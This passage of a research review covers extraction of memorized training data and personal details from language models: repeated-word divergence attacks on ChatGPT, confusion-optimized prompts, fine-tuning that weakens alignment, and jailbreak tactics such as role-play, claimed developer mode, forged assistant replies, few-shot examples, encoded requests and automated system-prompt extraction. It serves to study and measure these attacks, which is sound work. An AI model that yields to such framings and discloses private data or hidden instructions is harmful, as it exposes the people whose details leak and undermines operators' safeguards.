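The estimate for ChatGPT was at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues warn that this is probably far too low, because the method needs much more data than they had. It had already underestimated the total for GPT-J, giving 3.6 million sequences after a billion tokens of output. They then extracted over 30 million by generating 500 times as much text.

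So they also compared ChatGPT's curve with GPT-J's. If the two had the same shape, ChatGPT would have memorized hundreds of millions of such sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This is a rough guess because the two curves may differ in shape.

### Disclosure and OpenAI's response

The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. In the meantime, other people independently noticed the strange behavior but did not realize that some of the text was training data.

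By the time the study came out in November, OpenAI had started to filter prompts that contained a single token repeated many times, according to *Bye Bye Bye*, a post on Dropbox's technical blog. ChatGPT also began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Both measures target prompts and leave the memorized text in the model. In the 2025 version of their study, Nasr and colleagues write that OpenAI has patched this attack but that the general problem of divergence remains.

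### Why repetition breaks the assistant format

Nasr and colleagues measured this instability in the Instruct model because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for the chat model. After the Instruct model had repeated a one-token word about 250 times, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words made of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. Similarly, only one-token words led ChatGPT to output training data.

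The researchers suspected that repetition imitates a document boundary. During training, developers join many documents into long sequences and put a special marker between them. A model learns that the text before a marker doesn't help predict the text after it. If a long run of one word has a similar effect, the model ignores the user's instruction and writes as if it were starting a new document. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the internal signals for the repeated tokens became very similar to those for the marker that begins a text. But that model emitted no training data when it diverged, so the test supports only the claim that repetition imitates a boundary.

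Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the confusion to particular neurons. Language models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier tokens, giving each token a weight. Whatever the first token of a text is, it usually gets a very large weight in many layers, which seems to help the model write fluently. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In the models Yona and colleagues studied, the first attention layer marks the first token, and one or two neurons in an early layer greatly amplify its signal.

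A long run of identical tokens can acquire the same mark. Suppose an instruction has *k* tokens and the repeated word follows *n* times. The attention weights add up to 1, and the scores that determine them have a limited range, say from −*c* to *c*. The instruction's share of the attention then cannot exceed

$$\frac{k}{k + n e^{-2c}}$$

and this shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. With equal scores (*c* = 0), a 20-token instruction followed by 1,980 repetitions would get 1% of the attention. Nearly everything the model combines at that point comes from copies of one token, so the result looks almost the same as if that token stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues proved that the two become indistinguishable in the limit. In Llama 2, they observed the convergence within 500 repetitions.

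The researchers also tested whether the amplifying neurons cause the abnormally strong signal. Switching them off shrank the signal for both genuine first tokens and repeated ones in Llama 1, 2 and 3 and in a Mistral model. They then wrote a patch that keeps these neurons at their normal level after the first token. In their examples, the patched model no longer diverged, and its scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. A filter for repeated words would be a weaker fix, because the researchers found inputs without exact repetition that set off the same neurons.

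This part of the explanation therefore has experimental support, at least in open models. Some words don't produce an attention sink no matter how often they are repeated, and the details of the first layer differ between models. Nobody has run the same tests on ChatGPT, whose weights are not public.

Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear why models then leak training data. Their main example of a leak, from a Pythia model, was a loose paraphrase of a web page.

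Nasr and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT leaked so much training data because OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times. Companies often train a smaller model for longer than usual because it is cheaper to run, and they may reuse text because good text is limited. In other models, the researchers confirmed that more passes over the data made a larger share of it extractable. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained ChatGPT this way.

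### Divergence in other models

Other models diverge too, but they leak much less. In the 2025 version of the study, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 open models, and all diverged. A small OPT model diverged 32% of the time, and a Pythia model of similar size 85% of the time. But the Pythia models produced memorized text in less than 0.05% of cases, and the largest Llama 1 model in less than 0.14%. The attack did not work on GPT-4.

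Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent text were copied from known web text. The copied tokens came from only 23 documents. The test cost $113, more than half the price of the ChatGPT attack, which had recovered thousands of passages.

Google later ran the same kind of test on newer models. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives divergence rates of about 69% for the smaller Gemini 2.0 models and 59% for the Gemini 2.5 family, both higher than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the models did not diverge, they had often refused to repeat the text or misunderstood the request. Only about 0.2% of the divergent text was memorized, and much of that was boilerplate code or standard web content.

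Google also ran a prefix attack on more than 700,000 of its own training documents. The new models completed far fewer than earlier Google models had, and a scanner found no personal information in the matches. Both tests can miss memorized text in an aligned model, so the decline might reflect less memorization, stronger guardrails or both.

A high divergence rate is therefore a poor measure of privacy risk, which also depends on how much the model has memorized and what kind of text it produces after diverging.

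### Confusing the model on purpose

Repetition is an unreliable way to extract training data, and Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a better one. They gave 500 repetition prompts to the base model Llama 2 70B, which diverged on 78% of them, usually into meaningless text. It rarely produced training data, but when it did, they noticed that its next-token predictions had first been highly uncertain for a stretch.

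They measured this uncertainty as entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{u} P(u \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\log_2 P(u \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary. If the model assigns all the probability to one token, the entropy is 0 bits. If it splits the probability equally between two tokens, the entropy is 1 bit, and for an equal split among 128 tokens it is 7 bits.

Ko and colleagues reasoned that if confusion comes before a leak, an attacker should try to cause confusion. They used an optimization program to search for short token strings that kept the model's average entropy as high as possible. The strings look like gibberish. The search uses the model's internal calculations, so it requires access to the weights, but it requires no knowledge of the training data.

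For each attack, they generated 500 outputs and counted those containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from public training collections. They compared the optimized strings with four simpler prompts: repeated words, repeated end-of-text markers, Wikipedia snippets, and strings of 20 random tokens. The table shows the share of outputs with a verbatim match.

| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
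|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Repeated end-of-text marker | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia snippet | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Optimized for confusion | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

The optimized strings worked best on every model, and roughly twice as well as random tokens on the two large ones. These percentages count whole outputs, so they are not comparable with the token rates that Nasr and colleagues reported for ChatGPT. Much of the extracted text that the researchers show is public and formulaic, such as encyclopedia entries, software download pages and a school's welcome message.

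The attack clearly works better than the alternatives, but the evidence for the theory behind it is weaker. The repeated-word attack produced just one verbatim match in 500 attempts on Llama 2, so the original observation may rest on a single case. Ko and colleagues therefore also tested other attacks. With random tokens, the average entropy was 6.64 bits just before a memorized passage and 6.10 bits at the start of outputs that contained none, equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens instead of 69. In models they had fine-tuned and then prompted with Wikipedia snippets, the gap was much larger (7.21 bits against 3.81). But these comparisons use different positions in the output, and entropy may vary with position regardless of memorization.

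A variant of the attack also casts doubt on whether the confusion must be sustained. When the researchers maximized the entropy only at the end of the string, the success rate on Llama 1 was 16.4%, slightly higher than with the main method, but it was lower on the other two models.

Ko and colleagues suggest that high uncertainty is necessary for a leak, though they don't claim it is sufficient. It can't be necessary for extraction in general, because in a prefix attack the true opening makes the model more certain of what comes next, and the memorized text follows. The claim is more plausible for attacks in which the model has to reach a memorized passage without being given its opening. Even there, uncertainty could be a side effect. A model that is no longer following its prompt and is about to start a new document has many possible first words, so its entropy would be high whether or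 not confusion causes the leak.

### Weakening the alignment

Alignment made extraction much harder in these experiments. Repeated words produced no matches from the three aligned Llama models that Ko and colleagues tested. On the aligned version of Llama 2 70B, their optimized strings and random tokens both had a success rate of 1.2%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions paired with wrong answers and prompted them without the usual chat format. This raised the verbatim rate to 3.0% for the aligned Llama 2 70B, 6.0% for Llama 3 70B and 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The higher figures in the study's summary, 18.8% for Llama 3 70B and 10.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, include outputs with up to 10 mismatched tokens.

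Most of the improvement on Llama 2 came from the fine-tuning. Random tokens reached 2.4% on the fine-tuned model, and the optimized strings reached 3.0%, a difference of three outputs in 500.

Fine-tuning had already worked on commercial models. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to continue text instead of answering it, for about $3. They did the same to GPT-4 for about $30, using special research access. They trained each model on 1,000 examples, either ordinary documents from the Pile or passages already extracted from ChatGPT. They then prompted the models with 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and measured the share of output tokens that matched web text.

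| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on ordinary documents | Fine-tuned on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The highest rate for GPT-3.5 is about 210 times the rate before fine-tuning, and nearly six times the rate for the repeated-word attack. (The researchers also describe the increase as more than 900-fold, apparently by comparing it with the 0.02% from their larger test.)

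Fine-tuning also let the attacker choose a target. The researchers gave the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the openings of passages that ChatGPT had already leaked, excluding those used for fine-tuning. It produced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of them. For excerpts from published books, which may or may not have been in the training data, the rate was about 4%, and about 6% for GPT-4. A dispute arose in 2026 over whether this kind of attack recovers books that a model had already memorized.

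### Whether alignment removes training data

Nasr and colleagues checked whether the recovered text could have come from the fine-tuning data. None of the 50-token sequences produced by the GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on extracted passages appeared in the fine-tuning examples. For GPT-4, 94 of about 195,000 sequences did, and those were meaningless lists of letters. A thousand short examples can't teach a model the exact wording of thousands of unrelated documents, so the models must have memorized the documents' text in earlier training.

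A simpler experiment in the 2023 study supports the same conclusion without any fine-tuning by the researchers. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, even though it had generated all of them before. The Instruct model completed 75%. The two models had probably gone through different later training, so the passages both could produce most likely came from the original training data.

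Alignment therefore made the model withhold these passages but did not erase them. The experiment provides weaker evidence about the rest of the training data, because the researchers could test only passages that had already leaked. Any passages that alignment had erased would have been missing from the sample.

The base Llama 2 70B model had an extraction rate of 4.11%, while the aligned version reached only 1.44% even after the more effective fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues think a stronger attack might recover the rest. Alignment may also have weakened some of the memorized passages so much that no practical attack would recover them.

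## Contextual manipulation through roles, pretexts and staged conversations

An attacker who cannot fine-tune a chatbot or inspect its weights can still disguise a request. The attacker might ask for someone's phone number inside a story, after claiming special permission, or late in a conversation in which the chatbot seems to have already agreed. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this idea on personal data, and later privacy studies build on it.

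### The 2023 experiment on ChatGPT

The researchers could not see ChatGPT's training data, so they chose details that it probably included. They used the Enron archive for 88 email addresses at the company's domain, 100 less frequent addresses at other domains, and 300 phone numbers. They used university web pages for 50 email addresses and 50 phone numbers of computer science professors.

The researchers asked ChatGPT for each detail in three ways. The first was a plain question. In the second, they gave it a widely shared prompt that assigned it the role of an unrestricted model, let it reply, and then asked for the detail. The third was a staged conversation in which they wrote ChatGPT's reply themselves, so that it appeared to have accepted the role, and added an invitation to guess. A chatbot's only record of its earlier replies is the text in its input, so it has no reliable way to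 detect a forged one.

The table shows how many replies contained something in the right format, such as an email address, and how many were correct.

| Targets | Plain question: answered / correct | Role: answered / correct | Staged conversation: answered / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 Enron addresses | 0 / 0 | 46 / 26 | 85 / 37 |
| 100 addresses at other domains | 1 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| 50 professors' addresses | 1 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 48 / 2 |
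| 300 Enron phone numbers | 0 / 0 | 77 / 0 | 101 / 0 |
| 50 professors' phone numbers | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 20 / 0 |

Staging the conversation made ChatGPT answer far more often, but most of the extra answers were wrong. For the professors, it produced 38 more addresses but no more correct ones. For the Enron addresses, it produced 11 more correct ones, but the share of answers that were correct fell from 57% to 44%. Collecting five answers per person and keeping the most common one raised the number of correct Enron addresses to 52 of 88, but still found none of the 100 addresses at other domains.

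Li and colleagues suggest that well-known people face a higher risk, which is plausible because their details appear on more web pages, but this experiment can't confirm it. Most of the frequent Enron addresses followed a simple naming pattern, and the researchers warn that ChatGPT may have guessed them. The phone numbers had no such pattern, and ChatGPT got none of the 350 completely right. Some answers matched at least six consecutive digits of the true number, but these were usually the area code and exchange, which phones in one office often share.

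The most convincing evidence of memorization came from a side experiment in which the researchers gave ChatGPT the sender, recipient, date and subject of 50 Enron emails and asked for the text. Most replies bore little resemblance to the originals, but ChatGPT reproduced one email of several paragraphs word for word, which it could not have done by applying a naming rule.

Later tests also found that the addresses models give are often wrong. When Li and colleagues tried the staged conversation on three small open models, Vicuna gave 59 of the 88 Enron addresses and got 3 right, Llama 2 gave 28 and got 8 right, and Guanaco gave 3 and got none right. In *PIG*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried seven jailbreak methods for extracting Enron addresses from four open chatbots. Unless the prompt also contained example addresses, no method got more than 0.5% of the Enron addresses right on any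 model.

A chatbot that searches the web can also return personal data that its model has not memorized. When Li and colleagues put plain questions to one such chatbot, Microsoft's New Bing, it returned 47 of the 50 professors' email addresses and 24 of their phone numbers. They attribute this mostly to the search engine, so these answers are not evidence of memorization.

### Two proposed causes

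Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why a role or a forged reply can change the answer of a model that has learned to refuse. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. The second, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of situations than the text from which the model learned its abilities, so the model can understand some requests that it has never learned to refuse.

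They tested the first idea on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used or collected in their own safety testing. GPT-4 complied with 3% of them when asked plainly and 22% when the prompt also told it to begin with an enthusiastic phrase. With a neutral greeting instead, the rate was 6%, so the wording of the opening mattered. A refusal is an unlikely continuation of an enthusiastic start, so the model's training to predict text works against its safety training. Adding rules against common refusal phrases to the plain request raised compliance to 25%, and reversing those rules reduced it to zero.

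For the second idea, they encoded the requests in a format for storing data as text. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not understand the request. The more capable model was easier to attack because it could understand encoded requests, which its safety training did not cover.

Wei and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, so their evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for jailbreaks are still poorly understood. The causes also overlap. If a model reveals a secret inside a story, its training to follow instructions may have outweighed its safety training, or its safety training may have included too few stories.

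Training on more examples of refusals should help with mismatched generalization, at least in the situations the examples cover, but it can't remove a conflict between goals, because a developer wants a model that is both helpful and cautious. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will solve neither problem.

### Comparing tactics when the model has the information

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. It draws on earlier research and on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian language model, with privacy violations among the assigned goals. For attacks on personal data, five categories of tactics are enough: roles and fiction, claims of authority or legitimate purpose, conversations that build up to a request, examples of disclosure, and disguised text.

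Wang and colleagues compared several of these by placing private details, such as bank account numbers, in a model's system prompt and then asking for them. The model did not have to recall the details from its training data, so the results mainly show how well its guardrails worked. The table gives the share of requests that revealed the detail when the system prompt contained no special warning about privacy.

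| Tactic | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.4% | 89.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Nested fiction | 10.0% | 23.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Five examples of disclosure | 7.1% | 99.3% | 5.7% | 20.0% |
| Request disguised as code | 28.6% | 80.7% | 97.1% | 82.9% |
| Request in another language | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures for the two commercial models are all multiples of one thirty-fifth, so they probably rest on only 35 requests per tactic. The scoring is also odd, because Claude 3.5 revealed the detail in 20.0% of cases with examples, yet 97.1% of its replies counted as refusals. Only the large differences in the table are therefore informative.

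### Roles and fictional frames

In a role-play, the attacker tells the model to play someone who would disclose the information, or to write a scene in which a character discloses it. This mainly gets around refusal training, because the request looks like creative writing. It can also weaken a system instruction, since a rule about the model's own conduct may not clearly apply to a character.

Competing objectives explain much of this, because staying in character is part of following instructions. But it also matters whether safety training covers role-play. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with 75% of the harmful requests under the most effective role-play. Claude v1.3 refused all of them under every role-play, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play, but it also refused a harmless request under the same role-plays.

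Role-play has worked poorly for extracting personal data. Wei and colleagues ran a small privacy test with two handwritten requests, and none of their role-plays obtained personal data from either model. GPT-4 answered at least one of the same requests when asked directly, so the role may have made it more likely to refuse.

Another weakness of fictional prompts is that the model can invent details, since a story that needs a phone number can use any number. GPT-4o never refused the nested-fiction prompts used by Wang and colleagues, but it revealed the true detail only 14.3% of the time. Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PrivacyEvalClaw* that automated judges disagree about whether a private detail in a fictional narrative counts as a disclosure.

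### Claimed authority and legitimate purposes

An attacker using a pretext makes the request openly but gives a reason to grant it. The attacker may claim to be an administrator, claim that the model is running in a special mode, or mention research or a security check. A chatbot usually can't verify any of this. Pretexts work against the system instruction in particular, because the model reads the operator's rules and the attacker's claim in the same stream of text. They can also mislead an input filter that tries to judge the user's intent.

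Pretexts are the clearest case of competing objectives. A helpful assistant should consider the purpose of a request, and many requests for contact details are legitimate. A professor's office number, for example, may be on a public web page. The same question can be proper from a student but harmful from a stalker, and training a model to ignore stated purposes would make it less helpful.

Most of the evidence concerns harmful requests. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that rewriting such requests using principles of persuasion increased success on every model tested, by about 56% to 97%. In a review of earlier work, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that stronger models can be more susceptible to persuasion than weaker ones, which suggests that a lack of understanding is not the only problem.

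The closest result for privacy comes from Li and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT a role prompt that combined an unrestricted character with a claim that the model was in developer mode. The prompt obtained 26 correct Enron addresses, while a plain question obtained none. The experiment can't separate the effect of the character from that of the claim. In a small privacy test by Wei and colleagues, similar developer-mode prompts failed on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

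### Conversations that build up to the request

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Each message may look harmless, and later ones refer to what the chatbot has already said, so a filter that checks one message at a time will miss the purpose. The staged conversation used by Li and colleagues skips the gradual persuasion by including a forged reply in which the chatbot has already agreed. This requires an interface that lets the user supply the conversation history, such as the API they used.

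In *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested whether these attacks succeed only because they use longer inputs and more attempts. They found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps than on matched increases in length or number of queries. A monitor that checks the whole conversation can detect some attacks that can't be detected from any single message. If the attacker splits the task between separate conversations and combines the answers afterward, the monitor also needs to link those conversations. These experiments concerned harmful requests in general, but an attacker can easily split up a request for a person's details in the same way.

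Both causes could contribute. After a series of cooperative replies, another cooperative reply is the most likely continuation, so text prediction conflicts with safety. And if most safety training uses single requests, a model will have little training in recognizing an attack that builds gradually over several turns.

In the ChatGPT experiment, the model gave addresses for 48 of 50 professors after staging, compared with 10 before. But the staged version included both a forged agreement and an invitation to guess that the role version lacked, and a cleaner test would have added them one at a time. The invitation alone might explain why ChatGPT produced so many wrong addresses.

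### Examples that make disclosure look normal

Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a model shown several questions about private details, each followed by a direct answer, is likely to answer the next one directly too. The examples can use invented people and random numbers, so an input filter may detect nothing sensitive. The attack mainly targets refusal training, because a refusal would have to break the pattern set by the examples.

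This also exploits a conflict between text prediction and safety, and its effect depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with a system prompt that told the models to protect private information. Adding five examples then raised the share of details revealed from 0.7% to 27.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 2.5% to 58.6% for Vicuna 7B. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 revealed nothing with or without the examples. Using more examples, up to 50, made little further difference.

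The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Wang and colleagues used an optimization program to revise the examples on open models, whose internal calculations they could see, and then tried the successful prompts on the commercial models. GPT-4o revealed 97.1% of the details under the ordinary system prompt and 77.1% under the protective one, while Claude 3.5 revealed 85.7% and 31.4%. The optimization probably also found wording that the safety training did not cover, since the original examples should have worked nearly as well if only their patterns mattered.

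### Disguised and reworded text

The last tactic changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. An attacker might encode it, present it as a programming task, split it into pieces, translate it or replace the words that a filter looks for. This makes the request harder for input filters to detect, especially if they are less capable than the chatbot they protect, and it can also get past refusal training. If the reply is encoded, an output filter that searches for phone numbers may miss them.

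Under mismatched generalization, such disguises should work best on models capable enough to understand them, and the results of Wang and colleagues fit this well. Requests disguised as code obtained 97.1% of the details from GPT-4o and 28.6% from Llama 2 7B. Requests in a cipher obtained 74.3% from GPT-4o, but 0.4% from Llama 2 and none from Vicuna. The two small models hardly ever refused the cipher requests, so they probably failed to understand them.

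Other languages are a useful exception. They obtained 98.6% of the details from Mistral 7B and none from Llama 3, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, which refused nearly every time. Safety training can therefore extend to unfamiliar forms of a request, or developers can extend it deliberately. (Translating the opening of a memorized document is a different technique, because the attacker there wants the model to recognize the text.)

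Attackers can combine tactics. In the main experiment by Wei and colleagues, the strongest combination made GPT-4 comply with 94% of the harmful requests, more than any of its component tactics did alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats the failure of defenses against combined attacks as evidence of mismatched generalization, arguing that safety training covers the single tactics but not their combinations. That is reasonable, but a combination may also put more pressure on the model to be helpful, and we cannot tell from its success alone which cause was responsible.

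### Automated search for prompts

All these tactics require someone to think of a good pretext. Researchers have begun to automate this work by having one language model write prompts for another. A program scores each reply by its similarity to the hidden text, and the scores guide the next round of prompts.

Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, used this method to look for memorized training text. They turned each passage into an instruction, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 24 variations, kept the best one and repeated the process three times. A naive program would soon discover that the easiest way to obtain a passage is to include it in the prompt and ask for it back. To prevent this, they scored each prompt *p* as

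$$\text{score}(p) = \alpha\,S(\text{reply}, d) - (1-\alpha)\,S(p, d)$$

where *d* is the hidden part of the passage, *S* measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. With equal weights, a prompt that contains the whole passage and gets all of it back scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A prompt that overlaps with 10% of the passage and obtains 36% of it scores 0.13.

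The optimized prompts produced on average 23.7% more overlap with the training text than the true openings did. For computer code and the aligned model Tulu, the overlap rose from 27.4% to 35.9%. GPT-4 refused 13.65% of requests to continue passages from Harry Potter books and GPT-4o refused 26.19%, but neither refused any of the 300 optimized prompts.

These figures overstate what the models had memorized. In one comparison, the overlap was 23.3% for books in the training data and 16.7% for books outside it. Most of the overlap therefore reflects common phrases and whatever the prompt revealed about the passage. The 6.6-percentage-point gap is better evidence of memorization.

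In *PrivAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) went further and trained the model that writes the prompts. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. If they had rewarded only exact copies, almost every attempt would have earned zero and the model would have learned nothing. They instead based the reward on how few word changes would turn the closest stretch of the reply into the hidden text. For example, if the hidden text is "green side door" and the reply includes "green back door", only one word is wrong, so the prompt earns a high reward.

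System prompts were a relatively easy target. PrivAgent's average similarity scores on six models ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it beat the other methods on five of them. It also appeared to succeed on all 12 custom chatbots the researchers chose from OpenAI's GPT Store, although they judged this by eye because the true prompts were secret. In *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 14 kinds of attack on system prompts, every model was vulnerable when it had no defensive instruction. The best single attack on GPT-4 succeeded 99% of the time.

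Training data was much harder to extract, because the target is one of many millions of passages and the model may not have memorized it. Nie and colleagues therefore divided the search into two stages. The prompt writer first looked for any output that matched the published training data of OLMo, an open model. It then tried to recover more of a promising passage.

With a limit of 20,000 queries, the full attack produced a match in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for the first stage alone and 0.04% for a repeated-word prompt like the one used on ChatGPT. These rates count successful attempts rather than different passages, and the second stage repeatedly returns to a chosen passage, so many of the matches could be the same text. The researchers acknowledge that all the methods extracted only a very small part of the training data.

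Their prompts for training data also began from strings of repeated symbols, so this attack resembles divergence more than a pretext. Both automated methods need access to training text to learn, so they suit auditors better than outsiders looking for unknown secrets.

### Compliance cues and recall cues

Context can help an attacker in two ways. A compliance cue makes the model more willing to answer. A recall cue makes the memorized text a more probable answer, usually because it resembles what surrounded that text in training. For a single piece of information,

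$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{answer}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer})$$

and a compliance cue acts on the first factor, while a recall cue acts on the second. A role or a claim of authority is mainly a compliance cue. The original email header above a phone number is mainly a recall cue. GPT-J, a base model with no refusal training, shows the second effect on its own: as described earlier, it produced far more Enron phone numbers when it had the true preceding text.

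In the ChatGPT experiment, staging raised the first factor for professors' addresses from 20% to 96%, but the second fell from 20% to about 4%, so the number of correct addresses stayed at two.

Wang and colleagues found an even sharper separation between avoiding refusals and recovering data with the Enron addresses. Without example addresses in the question, their optimized prompts eliminated refusals in all four open models but recovered no correct addresses. With five examples, the models still almost never refused, and they got between 41.0% and 62.5% of the addresses right. Plain questions with five examples recovered only 9.5% to 47.0%, so removing refusals did help once the examples were included.

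The examples may have improved recall, since a list of names and addresses resembles pages that the models saw in training. But examples of Enron addresses would also reveal the company's domain and naming rule, and a model could then work out many addresses it had never memorized. The experiment does not separate this third effect, better guessing, from recall.

A success rate based only on compliance can be very misleading. Nakka and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak strategies on five models, asking for 70 kinds of personal information about 50 people named in the Enron emails. Human reviewers labeled 218 of 350 sampled replies as disclosures. But the researchers believe the details they asked for were never in the Enron archive, so these disclosures are not evidence that the models recalled the emails.

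### How an experiment could separate the effects

A good experiment would vary the pretext and the context from the original document independently, asking each question with neither, with each alone, and with both. The targets should be random strings, such as phone numbers, that the model can't derive from a name. If the pretext raises the number of answers but not their accuracy, it is a compliance cue. If the document context raises accuracy even in a model that never refuses, it is a recall cue.

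Comparing accuracy among answers can mislead, however, because a model may answer only the questions it is likely to get right. A pretext that makes it answer everything will then lower its average accuracy, even though what it has memorized is unchanged. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep refusals from affecting the result by supplying the beginning of an answer for every question and measuring the probability of the true detail that follows.

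Better guessing remains a problem, and the remedy is to repeat the measurement on similar details that were not in the training data. The effect on recall, *R*, is the difference between the two gains:

$$R = \left[\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{cue})}{P(s \mid \text{no cue})}\right]_{\text{in training}} - \left[\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{cue})}{P(s \mid \text{no cue})}\right]_{\text{not in training}}$$

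Here *s* is the true detail, and each bracket is an average over many targets. Suppose the original context makes the true phone number 100 times more probable for people in the training data and 10 times more probable for people outside it, perhaps because it reveals the area code. Better guessing then accounts for a factor of 10 in the 100-fold increase, and recall accounts for the remaining factor of 10.

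The records included in training and those left out need to be alike in every other respect. The most reliable way to ensure this is to invent the records and choose at random which ones to include, as *Hubble* did with its biographies. Testing a pretext attack this way would also require training the model to refuse, so that there is a guardrail to defeat.

Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial chatbot, because they don't control its training and usually can't supply the start of its answer. They can still report refusals, answers and correct answers separately, as Li and colleagues did in 2023, and ask the same questions about invented people.

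## Personal data, credentials, code and books that have been recovered

Researchers have recovered phone numbers, login credentials, source code, whole novels and stretches of DNA from language models. Most of this material was already on the web, because most training data comes from there. The table lists the main examples, two of which come from specialized models. *Do Not Give Away My Secrets* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested coding assistants, and *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of DNA.

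| Data | Study | Model | Prompt | Amount recovered | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed web text | Carlini and colleagues | GPT-2 | None, or a few words from the web | 604 passages, 32 with contact details | Yes, though some had since disappeared |
| Mixed web text | Nasr and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | A word to repeat forever | 27,171 passages | Yes |
| Contact details on web pages | Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J | The text before each detail | 15.5% of email addresses, 16.5% of phone numbers | Yes |
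| Enron phone numbers | Zhou and colleagues | GPT-J | The text before each number | 10.2% of 500 | Yes |
| Enron contact details used in fine-tuning | Wang and Asokan | LLaDA-8B | Emails with the details redacted | 40.5% of email addresses, 28.9% of phone numbers | Yes, as a stand-in for private records |
| Credentials in code | Huang and colleagues | GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer | Code files with the credential removed | 2,831 plausible strings, at least two of which worked | Some, on GitHub |
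| DNA of bacterial viruses and plasmids | Mao and colleagues | Evo 2 7B | A short stretch of DNA | 22 uniquely matched stretches | Yes |
| Novels | Cooper and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | A book's first few words | Nearly all of one novel | Published, but in copyright |
| Novels | Ahmed and colleagues | Four commercial models | A book's opening, then requests to continue | 4.0% to 95.8% of one novel | Published, but in copyright |

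### Contact details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues sorted the 604 passages they recovered from GPT-2 into overlapping categories. News was the largest, with 109 passages, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Among the passages that were not news, 46 named individual people. Thirty-two passages contained contact details, such as phone numbers and social media accounts, half for businesses and half for private individuals.

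Some of the recovered text no longer appeared on the page it came from. A website's owner can delete a phone number, but a model trained before the deletion may still have it memorized.

ChatGPT leaked personal data much more often. Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of its outputs for strings that looked like phone numbers, email or street addresses, social media handles, names or birthdays. They then looked for the same strings in their collection of web text. They found memorized personal data in 16.9% of the outputs. When an output contained something that looked like personal data, it was real 85.8% of the time.

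The divergence attack recovers personal details far more accurately than Li and colleagues did by asking ChatGPT about particular people, which produced mostly wrong answers. This is because a model that has diverged reproduces text it has memorized, whereas a chatbot pressed for an answer will make something up. But the attacker can't choose whose details come out, so the attack is more useful for collecting contact details in bulk than for stalking someone.

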